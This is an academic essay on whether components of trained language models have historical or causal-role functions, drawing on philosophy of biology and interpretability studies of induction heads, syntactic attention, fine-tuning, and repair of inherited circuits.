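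In 1982, Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a feature that is useful now but that selection did not build for its present use. Feathers, for example, may have evolved for warmth before they helped birds fly. Other exaptations had no earlier use and began as by-products. Gould and Vrba reserved "function" for what selection had built a feature to do, and called an exaptation's present contribution an "effect". Millikan treats exaptations as one kind of causal-role function.

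Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction may be an exaptation, whether it had another function in the base model or was a by-product of pretraining. But once further training begins to shape a component for its new use, that use also becomes part of the component's history.

Brunet and colleagues separate a trait's origin from its maintenance. Positive selection spreads a new variant because of its effect, and purifying selection removes later changes that would spoil that effect. The strong historical account requires both for a trait to have a function, while a weaker version, which they criticise, requires only purifying selection. A trait that was once under selection but is no longer under either type is a relic.

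### Functions from learning

Evolution cannot explain what a single brain or network has learned. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) therefore allows processes besides evolution to give something a function, provided they stabilise a way of behaving because of its outcomes. Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists the three processes Shea discusses: natural selection, contribution to the individual's own survival, and learning from feedback. On this view, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the behaviour.

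A historical account of function can describe a task quite precisely. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit became stable because those things were usually flies, which are nutritious. The task is therefore to catch food, and the frog fails if it catches a speck of dirt. Similarly, an induction head formed because text that has occurred once tends to recur. If the text does not recur, the head fails at its task even though it has worked as it always does.

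Justin Garson's account stays closer to selection. He holds that functions come from differential reproduction or retention within a population. For example, synapses can compete, and the brain keeps some and prunes others. The population requirement rules out trivial cases, such as hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach. Each rock's survival makes no difference to the others, so the rocks do not form a population in Garson's sense, and hardness is not their function.

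### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training is a form of artificial selection, because weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, just as traits that raise fitness do. The main difference they see is that mutations are random, while training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They do not think this matters, because either process makes clear what the goal is and what counts as pursuing it normally or abnormally.

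That reply does not address the lack of a population in training. On the formulation that Buller calls standard, an effect is a function only if there was selection for the trait over alternatives. Ordinary training has a single network, and each version replaces the one before. In 1984, Elliott Sober illustrated the difference between selection and individual change with a room full of children who can all read at a certain level. The school may have admitted only children who could already read at that level, or each child may have learned to. Selection is like the admission rule, but gradient descent is more like teaching because it changes the network's own weights.

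One answer is that the gradient compares the network with alternatives that never exist. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe the training of an imaginary credit-scoring network this way. The program checks whether small changes to the network's weights would have raised or lowered its error score, then adjusts the weights accordingly. In practice, calculus gives the answer, so no one has to build the altered networks.

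It also helps to compare gradient descent with a method that uses a real population. Suppose a developer makes many copies of a network with weights $\theta$ and adds small random noise $\sigma\epsilon$ to each, where $\epsilon$ has a mean of zero and a variance of one in every direction. The developer then shifts $\theta$ towards the copies with low loss and away from those with high loss. For small noise, $L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\approx L(\theta)+\sigma\,\epsilon\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$, so the average shift is

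$$-\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]\approx-\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\,(\epsilon\cdot\nabla L(\theta))\big]=-\nabla L(\theta),$$

which is the direction of gradient descent. The two methods can therefore produce the same head by nearly the same path. It would be odd if the head had a function in one case and none in the other. A strict selectionist could accept that oddity, since on that view it matters whether the alternatives really competed.

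Heads within a single network also compete to some extent, because once one head has removed most of an error, others that could have done so get a smaller gradient. But heads do not reproduce, and training rarely eliminates the ones that lose out. Gradient descent therefore fits poorly with accounts that require a reproducing population, and it is doubtful whether it fits Garson's. It fits Shea's account well, because feedback on the outcomes of the network's behaviour stabilises that behaviour.

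### A working definition

In a trained network, a component's historical function is an effect that lowered the training loss and that explains why the component's weights took or kept their values. The first condition excludes the inactivity of a neuron that never activates, which preserves the neuron's weights without lowering the loss. The second excludes side effects. For example, a head that copies names may also slightly increase the norm of the residual stream. If that increase never affected the loss, it is not part of the head's function, just as making noise is not part of the heart's function.

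On the historical account, a component's function depends on loss over all the training text, so its effect on a researcher's chosen task may be misleading. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small look harmful on sentences about Mary and John, but if Wang and colleagues' speculation is right, their historical function is to curb overconfidence.

"Kept" covers parts that became necessary only after they appeared. Brunet and colleagues describe molecular features that arose by chance and that purifying selection then maintained because other parts had come to depend on them. Suppose a head starts training with a random constant in its output, and later layers learn to subtract it. The constant never improved the model, but changing it now would raise the loss. The definition gives the constant a function only if "lowered" means that the loss is lower than it would now be without the constant.

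### Measuring a component's share of the loss

Part of this history is measurable. In 2019, Janice Lan, Rosanne Liu and colleagues introduced loss change allocation, which divides the total fall in the loss among the network's parameters. At each step, it multiplies a parameter's gradient by the distance the parameter moved. The total for parameter $i$ is

$$A_i=\sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta_t)\,\big(\theta_{i,t+1}-\theta_{i,t}\big),\qquad \sum_i A_i\approx L(\theta_T)-L(\theta_0).$$

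If the gradient is −0.2 and the parameter rises by 0.01, the parameter contributes −0.002 to the change in loss, so it helped lower the loss. Adding up the contributions of a head's parameters gives the head's share. Lan and colleagues found that barely more than half of the parameters helped lower the loss in any given iteration, and that some whole layers raised it over training.

These shares depend on the order in which components formed. Suppose two heads with strengths $a$ and $b$ are useful only together, so that the loss is $L=1-ab$, and both strengths rise from 0 to 1. If they rise together, each head gets half the credit. If $b$ rises first, the loss doesn't change until $a$ begins to rise, and $a$ gets all the credit. A previous-token head and an induction head depend on each other similarly, so a head with a low share may still have been important.

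The method also credits parameters with lowering the loss without identifying which of their effects lowered it. A head's total could be the same whether it copied names, copied numbers, or helped a later head do either. Because the loss is an average over tokens, researchers can split the total by token and find, for example, that most of it comes from repeated names. But to learn how the head helped on those tokens, they would have to save checkpoints from the period in which the loss fell and intervene on the head's suspected effect in each one.

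Maintenance is even harder to measure this way. A parameter that never moves has an allocation of zero, even if changing it would ruin the model. If noise pushes a parameter away from its best value and the gradient brings it back, the rise and fall in the loss cancel. A simple sum that uses only the gradient at the start of each step can get this total wrong. With $L=w^2/2$, it counts a step from 0 to 0.1 as 0, because the gradient at 0 is 0, and the step back as −0.01. Lan and colleagues largely corrected this error with a more accurate form of integration. The correct total is still zero, so loss change allocation can help explain why weights took their values but not why they kept them.

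### A second history

Pretraining and post-training often reward different things, so a fine-tuned model has two training histories. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call next-token prediction a language model's proximate function, but they think reinforcement learning from human feedback can also give it functions that depend on the world outside the text. When raters reward truthful answers, what the model learns depends partly on whether its answers match the facts. On their view, it therefore acquires the function of giving true answers, and it fails at that function when it gives a false one.

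Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the models. A base model that answers "Warsaw" still succeeds at its task, because "Warsaw" is the most likely continuation. A model trained on human feedback fails if it gives the same answer, because that training stabilised correct answers.

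But raters reward what they believe, so they would have kept rewarding "Warsaw" if they hadn't heard the news either. Human feedback may therefore stabilise answers that raters approve of, which are often true but sometimes merely convincing. Truth affects the reward more directly in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, because the reward depends on correctness. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the prediction loss, so truth shapes the model only if people chose the examples for being true.

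Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning could decide whether a model's internal states are about the world. Pretraining produces most of what makes these models impressive, and GPT-3 did better than earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tests before it was fine-tuned itself. One could reply that a historical function depends on why a disposition is there, not on how much it adds to performance. That reply works better for the whole model than for its components. If fine-tuning neither shaped nor protected a circuit, the model may have a new task without the circuit having a new function.

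A component's function can also differ from the whole model's. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text, so pretraining alone may favour components that represent the world. Williams accepts this possibility and proposes a test. Researchers would adjust a layer's activations to match countries' real capitals more closely, then separately adjust them to match the cities people most often mention with each country. The two probably differ for Australia, where the capital is Canberra but people may mention Sydney more often. If matching the real capitals improves performance more, the model relies on the real relation between countries and their capitals. Researchers would have to judge a base model by how probable its text is, and a model trained on human feedback by how accurate its answers are.

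In 2023, Chen, Gan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two pretrained models. They pushed the activations for a city away from those that matched its true coordinates, and the models got worse at naming the city's country. As Williams notes, the researchers scored the answers by truth instead of probability and did not test the rival explanation from word statistics.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary function. Under the working definition, these examples cannot give a component a function, because they don't change any weights.

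### Kept for its effect or left alone

Suppose two weights are both 1 before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning loss contains the term $5(w_1-1)^2$ and does not depend on $w_2$. If noise moves both weights to 1.1, the loss rises by 0.05 and a gradient of 1 pushes $w_1$ back, but the gradient for $w_2$ is zero. The two weights look equally persistent, but only $w_1$ keeps its value because of its effect on the loss. In Brunet and colleagues' terms, something like purifying selection maintains $w_1$, while $w_2$ is a relic if pretraining once shaped it.

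While Luo and colleagues' model trained on English alone, its French representations were relics that nothing repaired, and they eventually decayed. The indirect-object circuit that Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned on correct sentences is more likely to have been maintained by training, because the fine-tuned model still depended on it for the task. With LoRA, the pretrained matrices stay the same because developers froze them, regardless of their function.

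A penalty for diverging from the reference model is a less obvious case. If noise disturbs a circuit and changes the model's outputs, the penalty can push the circuit back, even if the circuit does nothing to increase the reward. Because the penalty is part of the training loss, the circuit has the function, under the working definition, of keeping the outputs close to the reference model's.

Researchers could test whether fine-tuning maintains a circuit by slightly disturbing the circuit's weights partway through and then continuing on the same data. If the circuit regains its previous effect faster than random drift would restore it, fine-tuning is maintaining it. If it does not, the result is harder to interpret, because another component may have taken over its function.

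Historical accounts of function disagree about circuits that were learned in pretraining and that fine-tuning did not change. If the whole past counts, such a circuit keeps the function it had in pretraining. On Godfrey-Smith's version, only recent history counts, so the circuit loses that function once fine-tuning is the recent past. But a released model's weights no longer change, so nothing is maintaining any of its circuits, and "recent" must refer to some period before training stopped. That period could be the last thousand steps, the last stage or all of post-training.

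## Which account better explains an inherited circuit?

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of an inherited circuit and still disagree about its function. The disagreement matters to their work only if it leads them to try different experiments, or to expect different results from ablating the circuit, training the model further or testing it on unfamiliar text.

### What the final checkpoint can hide

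Naomi Saphra makes the best-known case for studying a network's history. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, criticises methods that examine only the finished model and ignore how it developed. In her opening example, Europeans thought for centuries that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was a gracious host. The feeding alone fits that description, and it took an evolutionary explanation to show that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird.

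Saphra suggests that some structures in networks may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because they lost their original use during training. Others may be side effects that never had a use. Ablation will not always identify either kind, because it puts the model into unfamiliar states, which alone may disrupt it. Later components may also have learned to cancel a vestigial signal, so removing only the signal would disrupt the model.

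In a September 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra described neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though their selectivity makes them seem essential. A network can therefore do well without selective neurons, but ordinary networks may still use theirs, because a network that never had them may have learned a different method.

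### Interfering with syntax during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, tested the idea on BERT language models that they pretrained from scratch. They tracked attention heads that link grammatically related words, for example by attending from "nests" to "ugly" in "ugly nests". To measure this syntactic attention, they used it to guess which word modifies which, and compared the guesses with a corpus of parsed newspaper text.

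In all three training runs, syntactic attention appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply on BLiMP, a test in which a model should prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The order suggests that syntactic attention made the improvement possible, but some other change could have caused both. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the loss to

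$$L=L_{\text{mask}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j),$$

where $L_{\text{mask}}$ is the usual loss for predicting masked words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps, with GLUE as a set of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned the models.

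| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training made the models worse at grammar, which counts against the idea that this attention is only a side effect. However, the penalty also stops heads from moving information between related words, and that alone might explain the result.

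The runs in which the researchers later removed the penalty help distinguish these explanations. Without syntactic attention, the models began to learn another strategy at about 6,000 steps. Syntactic attention still appeared if the penalty ended well before then, and it appeared earlier and more sharply than usual. If the penalty ended well after that point, there was no sudden rise in syntactic attention, and the models remained somewhat worse even with the penalty gone. Removing the penalty while the other strategy was forming did the most damage. The small advantage of a 3,000-step penalty was no longer significant after longer training.

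The intervention during training showed that syntactic attention helps a model learn grammar. Researchers who looked only at finished models could have concluded that it was irrelevant, because among ordinary BERT models trained from different random starting points, those with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar. The intervention did not show how much a finished model still relies on syntactic attention, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of the same abilities.

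### Heads that change jobs

A component can also have a traceable earlier function that differs from its current one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:". Induction heads could help by copying repeated patterns. Other heads, called function vector heads, carry a summary of the task. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much this restored the right answer.

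In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function vector heads began with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction.

After training, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors did not overlap in seven of the twelve models studied. Yet in most models, the function vector heads still ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. This could be because they were once induction heads.

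Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, the heads may perform both functions at once, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention is more divided. Yin and Steinhardt doubt this because ablating function vector heads with low induction scores still causes substantial harm. But their conjecture cannot explain function vector heads that never behaved like induction heads. Removing induction heads during training would test the conjecture, and they leave that experiment to future work.

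Ablation results depended on what the heads do now, so predictions based on their behaviour at step 1,000 would have been wrong. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads lowered accuracy on these tasks about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered it much more.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, compare networks to organisms, whose mature form is constrained by the need to develop from an embryo. They estimated how strongly the loss constrains each head's weights throughout the training of small two-layer transformers. Heads of the same type followed similar curves over time, but the curves did not capture every difference between heads. Two induction heads ended training with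 nearly the same value, and only a new measurement on computer code separated them. One mattered more for patterns involving punctuation and symbols.

### Why does a part have its properties?

In *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?*, Lotem Elber-Dorozko gives a philosophical argument for historical functions. When scientists find neurons that respond to faces, they often conclude that responding to faces is the neurons' function. Elber-Dorozko treats this as an inference to the best explanation, in which an observation supports the hypothesis that best explains it. The inference works only if having the function could explain why the neurons respond as they do.

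A causal role cannot explain why something has the properties that make it useful. For example, the use of diamonds in jewellery does not explain why they are beautiful. Similarly, neurons that respond to the orientation of lines can help an animal recognise objects, but this does not explain why they respond that way. Since a history of selection could explain it, Elber-Dorozko concludes that the functions this evidence supports must be historical.

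The main example is how animals represent the direction they are facing. In the fruit fly, the neurons that do this form a physical ring. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and neighbouring neurons represent neighbouring directions. In the mouse, the corresponding neurons are scattered, and a ring appears only when researchers mathematically compress recordings of the neurons' activity. Both arrangements could play the same causal role, but the fly evidence is more convincing. Elber-Dorozko thinks this is because the fly's orderly structure would be hard to explain unless representing direction had shaped it. The mouse pattern might be a by-product of some larger navigation system.

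The point about explanation also applies to language models. A name mover's contribution to an answer today does not explain why its weights copy names, and Cummins would agree. The point about evidence applies less well. Elber-Dorozko argues that neuroscientists cannot rely on testing predictions instead, because models of cognition specify too little about how neurons should implement them. A hypothesis about an attention head can be much more specific. If head 9.9 copies the name it attends to, patching it should change the answer in a particular way, and its value and output matrices should map each name to itself. Researchers can check both predictions without knowing the head's history.

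### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose one developer trains a network for a month and another types exactly the same numbers into a computer. Let $f_I(x;\theta)$ be the output on input $x$ of a network with weights $\theta$ under an intervention $I$, such as ablating a head. Then, for every input and every intervention,

$$\theta_A=\theta_B\quad\Rightarrow\quad f_I(x;\theta_A)=f_I(x;\theta_B).$$

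The two networks will also respond identically to further training with the same data, settings and random numbers, because each update depends on the current weights and not on how they were produced. Someone who could work out everything that follows from the weights would not make better predictions by also knowing the networks' history.

The example is far-fetched for a large model, but ablation works on the counting circuits that Jain and colleagues compiled from written programs just as it does on learned circuits.

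A defender of historical functions can accept all this and reply that a part's function is what it is supposed to do, and that this need not predict anything. They can also reply that history is useful in practice, because nobody can work out everything that follows from billions of weights. Researchers test a head on perhaps a few thousand prompts, and knowing how it was trained can suggest what it will do on other prompts.

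Identical weights are a much stronger condition than identical behaviour. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained two networks that gave nearly the same outputs, but the one that started from bilingual weights relearned Korean much faster. Someone could have predicted this from the networks' histories but not from their outputs alone. However, their weights also differed, so the result doesn't show that history has an effect beyond the weights it leaves behind.

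Explanations based on training history also need testing. Chen and colleagues could test theirs because they controlled the training, but the stepping-stone account of induction heads is based on the order of events. Saphra concedes in her essay that causal claims require interventions and that some claims about a trained model require no history.

Circuit research is mostly about causal roles. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrowest covers research that uses causal mechanisms inside a network to explain how its inputs lead to its outputs. That explanation does not include how a component originated.

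### Four inherited circuits

We can compare the accounts on circuits that have fared differently since pretraining. The last column of the table gives the effect that probably explains why each circuit formed.

| State of the circuit | Example | Contribution now | Likely effect in earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing its old job | GPT-2 small's name movers after training on correct sentences | Raise the score of the right name | Copying names from context |
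| Redirected | The backtracking signal in a distilled reasoning model | Makes backtracking more likely | Unknown |
| Silent | French representations during training on English | None on English text | Predicting French |
| Harmful | The box detector in an image classifier | Causes errors when the box is misplaced | Identifying objects by their boxes |

On both accounts, ablating the name movers should reduce the logit difference, as it did, and further training on the task should preserve them, because the loss now depends on them. History is most useful for predicting how the heads behave on new inputs. Pretraining text contains names in far more settings than the researchers' templates do, so the heads probably copy names in those settings too.

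For a redirected circuit, history poorly predicts the effect of ablation, as the function vector heads show. It may better predict how the circuit responds to new inputs. If training changed only how later layers respond to the backtracking signal, the signal should still appear wherever it did in the base model, which might be why it is often active in text where the reasoning model does not backtrack. Further training could also change those later layers again and end the backtracking while leaving the signal intact. But to find out what the signal originally did, researchers would have to intervene on the base model, so the historical explanation would depend on the signal's causal role at an earlier checkpoint.

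Neither account gives any reason to expect that ablating the silent French representations would change how the model processes English text. On a historical account, their function can still be to predict French. A causal-role theorist can say something similar, that they would contribute if the model had to process French. The effect of further training depends on whether the representations have decayed. Before the decay, Luo and colleagues' model recovered French immediately, and afterwards it did so much less readily. Its pretraining was the same in both cases, so knowing that pretraining had built the representations was not enough to predict the difference.

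Knowing the training history helps most with the harmful circuit. Ablating the box detector in Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier should change little on images without a box, where it has nothing to detect, but should help on images with a misplaced box. The clean images give a researcher no reason to test a misplaced box. The reason comes from the original training data, where boxes identified the objects in many images. The same history suggests that more training on clean images would leave the detector in place, which is mostly what happened.

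On a historical account, the box detector is working properly even when it causes an error, because it responds to boxes as training shaped it to. On a causal-role account, the detector contributes to the error, and it counts as harmful only by the standard of what developers want the classifier to do. The heads that make language models follow a wrong hint may be similar, since text that states an answer often repeats it later.

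### Does further training repair the damage?

To test whether fine-tuning actively maintains an inherited circuit, researchers could pause the training, make two copies of the model and its optimiser state, and weaken the circuit in one copy. They would then continue training both copies on the same examples in the same order. If $E$ is the circuit's measured effect on the task, the share of the damage repaired after $t$ steps is

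$$R_t=\frac{E^{\text{damaged}}_t-E^{\text{damaged}}_0}{E^{\text{intact}}_t-E^{\text{damaged}}_0}.$$

Suppose the damage lowers the circuit's effect from 2.0 to 0.5. If the effect in the damaged copy then rises to 1.7 while the intact copy stays at 2.0, $R_t=1.2/1.5=0.8$. The intact copy is necessary because fine-tuning may change the circuit even without damage. If the intact copy's effect also falls to 0.5, there is no longer any damage to repair and the ratio is undefined.

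*What should we forget?* (2025) used this kind of comparison in a model of memory, though not on a circuit in a neural network. When experience kept supplying the lost structure, 98% of the deficit disappeared. When the structure had appeared only early on, the damaged copy recovered none of it, although the undamaged copy still had it. When the world kept changing, the two copies became identical again, but both had learned the new conditions. A damaged copy can therefore match the undamaged one without returning to its original state.

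The damage also has to leave something for the gradient to act on. Suppose a head multiplies an input $x$ by a value weight $a$ and then by an output weight $b$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the head's output. The gradients for the two weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=g\,b\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=g\,a\,x.$$

If researchers set both weights to zero, both gradients are also zero, so the head cannot recover, however useful it was. Halving one weight instead avoids this problem. Training a third copy of the model on text that does not involve the circuit would show whether something other than the task is restoring the circuit, such as a penalty that pulls the weights towards their old values.

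Nobody seems to have run this full test on a circuit that a language model inherited from pretraining, but several experiments are related. Chhabra and colleagues damaged the indirect-object circuit by training GPT-2 small on sentences that ended with an unrelated name, such as "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie". The S-inhibition heads began to steer attention away from both names in the sentence, and the name movers stopped copying the right one. Retraining on correct sentences restored a circuit similar to the original, and head 9.9 recovered its old role and became stronger than before. This shows that direct training on a task can restore the same parts, but not that more general fine-tuning would.

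In another experiment, models regained an ability without restoring the parts that had carried it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned small language models to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They ranked neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the data.

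Before the damage, neurons that responded strongly to place names were most common in DistilBERT's last layer. After retraining, they were most common in layer 4, and they tended to be neurons that had already responded to similar words. This suggests that retraining restored the ability using other neurons. But the neurons were ranked relative to one another, so some surviving neurons would have moved up regardless of what they had learned. Lo and colleagues also did not ablate the newly top-ranked neurons to check that the model relied on them. In a second model, DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons, so a high ranking may not mean that a neuron is important.

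Recovered accuracy is even weaker evidence about a particular circuit. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed a quarter of the filters in two layers of an image network and found that accuracy recovered mostly during the first pass of retraining. Any of the remaining filters could have taken over the function of those removed.

The measure that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used could provide a cheaper check. It holds the rest of the network fixed, perturbs one head's weights $v$ around their current values $v^*$, and averages the rise in the loss:

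$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_v[\ell(v)]-\ell(v^*)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. If the value on the fine-tuning data were near zero, the loss would barely depend on the head's exact weights, and gradient descent would have little reason to correct damage to them. This would not replace the repair test, because it cannot show whether other heads would take over first.

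On Godfrey-Smith's version of the historical account, repair during fine-tuning would be good evidence that the circuit's function is current and not just left over from pretraining. But the calculation above uses only the present weights and the fine-tuning data. Whether training would maintain a circuit depends on the circuit's present effect on the loss, so the two accounts are most similar here.

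### Different questions and remaining conflicts

Saphra told Quanta that most researchers ask how a model works, whereas she asks why it works that way. This distinction resolves much of the apparent conflict between the causal-role and historical accounts. A circuit's causal role better explains what it contributes and what will happen if researchers remove it, while its history better explains why the model contains it and can suggest inputs that nobody has thought to test. Even calling a circuit "inherited" is a claim about its past, since a compiled copy with the same weights would not have inherited anything from pretraining.

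Philosophers of science call this kind of position explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several models suited to different aims. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They apply it to how to divide a network into parts, and argue that the best division for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best for understanding how it generalises. The same reasoning applies to functions, provided that researchers say which kind of function they mean.

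Pluralism does not settle what counts as a malfunction. A causal-role analysis gives no clear reason to call head 9.9 broken after training on wrong answers. On a historical account, the answer depends on which training counts: the head no longer performs the function it acquired in pretraining, but it does perform the one it acquired in recent training. The measurements are the same either way, so a developer who wants to "repair" the head has to choose the standard.

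The accounts can also lead to different conclusions from incomplete evidence. Suppose a head copies the right word in every test, but all the tests use people's names. It might copy only people's names, or it might copy any capitalised word. Someone guided by history may favour the broader description, because copying place names would also have lowered the pretraining loss. Someone guided by causal roles may reply that the tests fit both descriptions equally well. Researchers can resolve the disagreement by patching the head on sentences about Paris and Rome.
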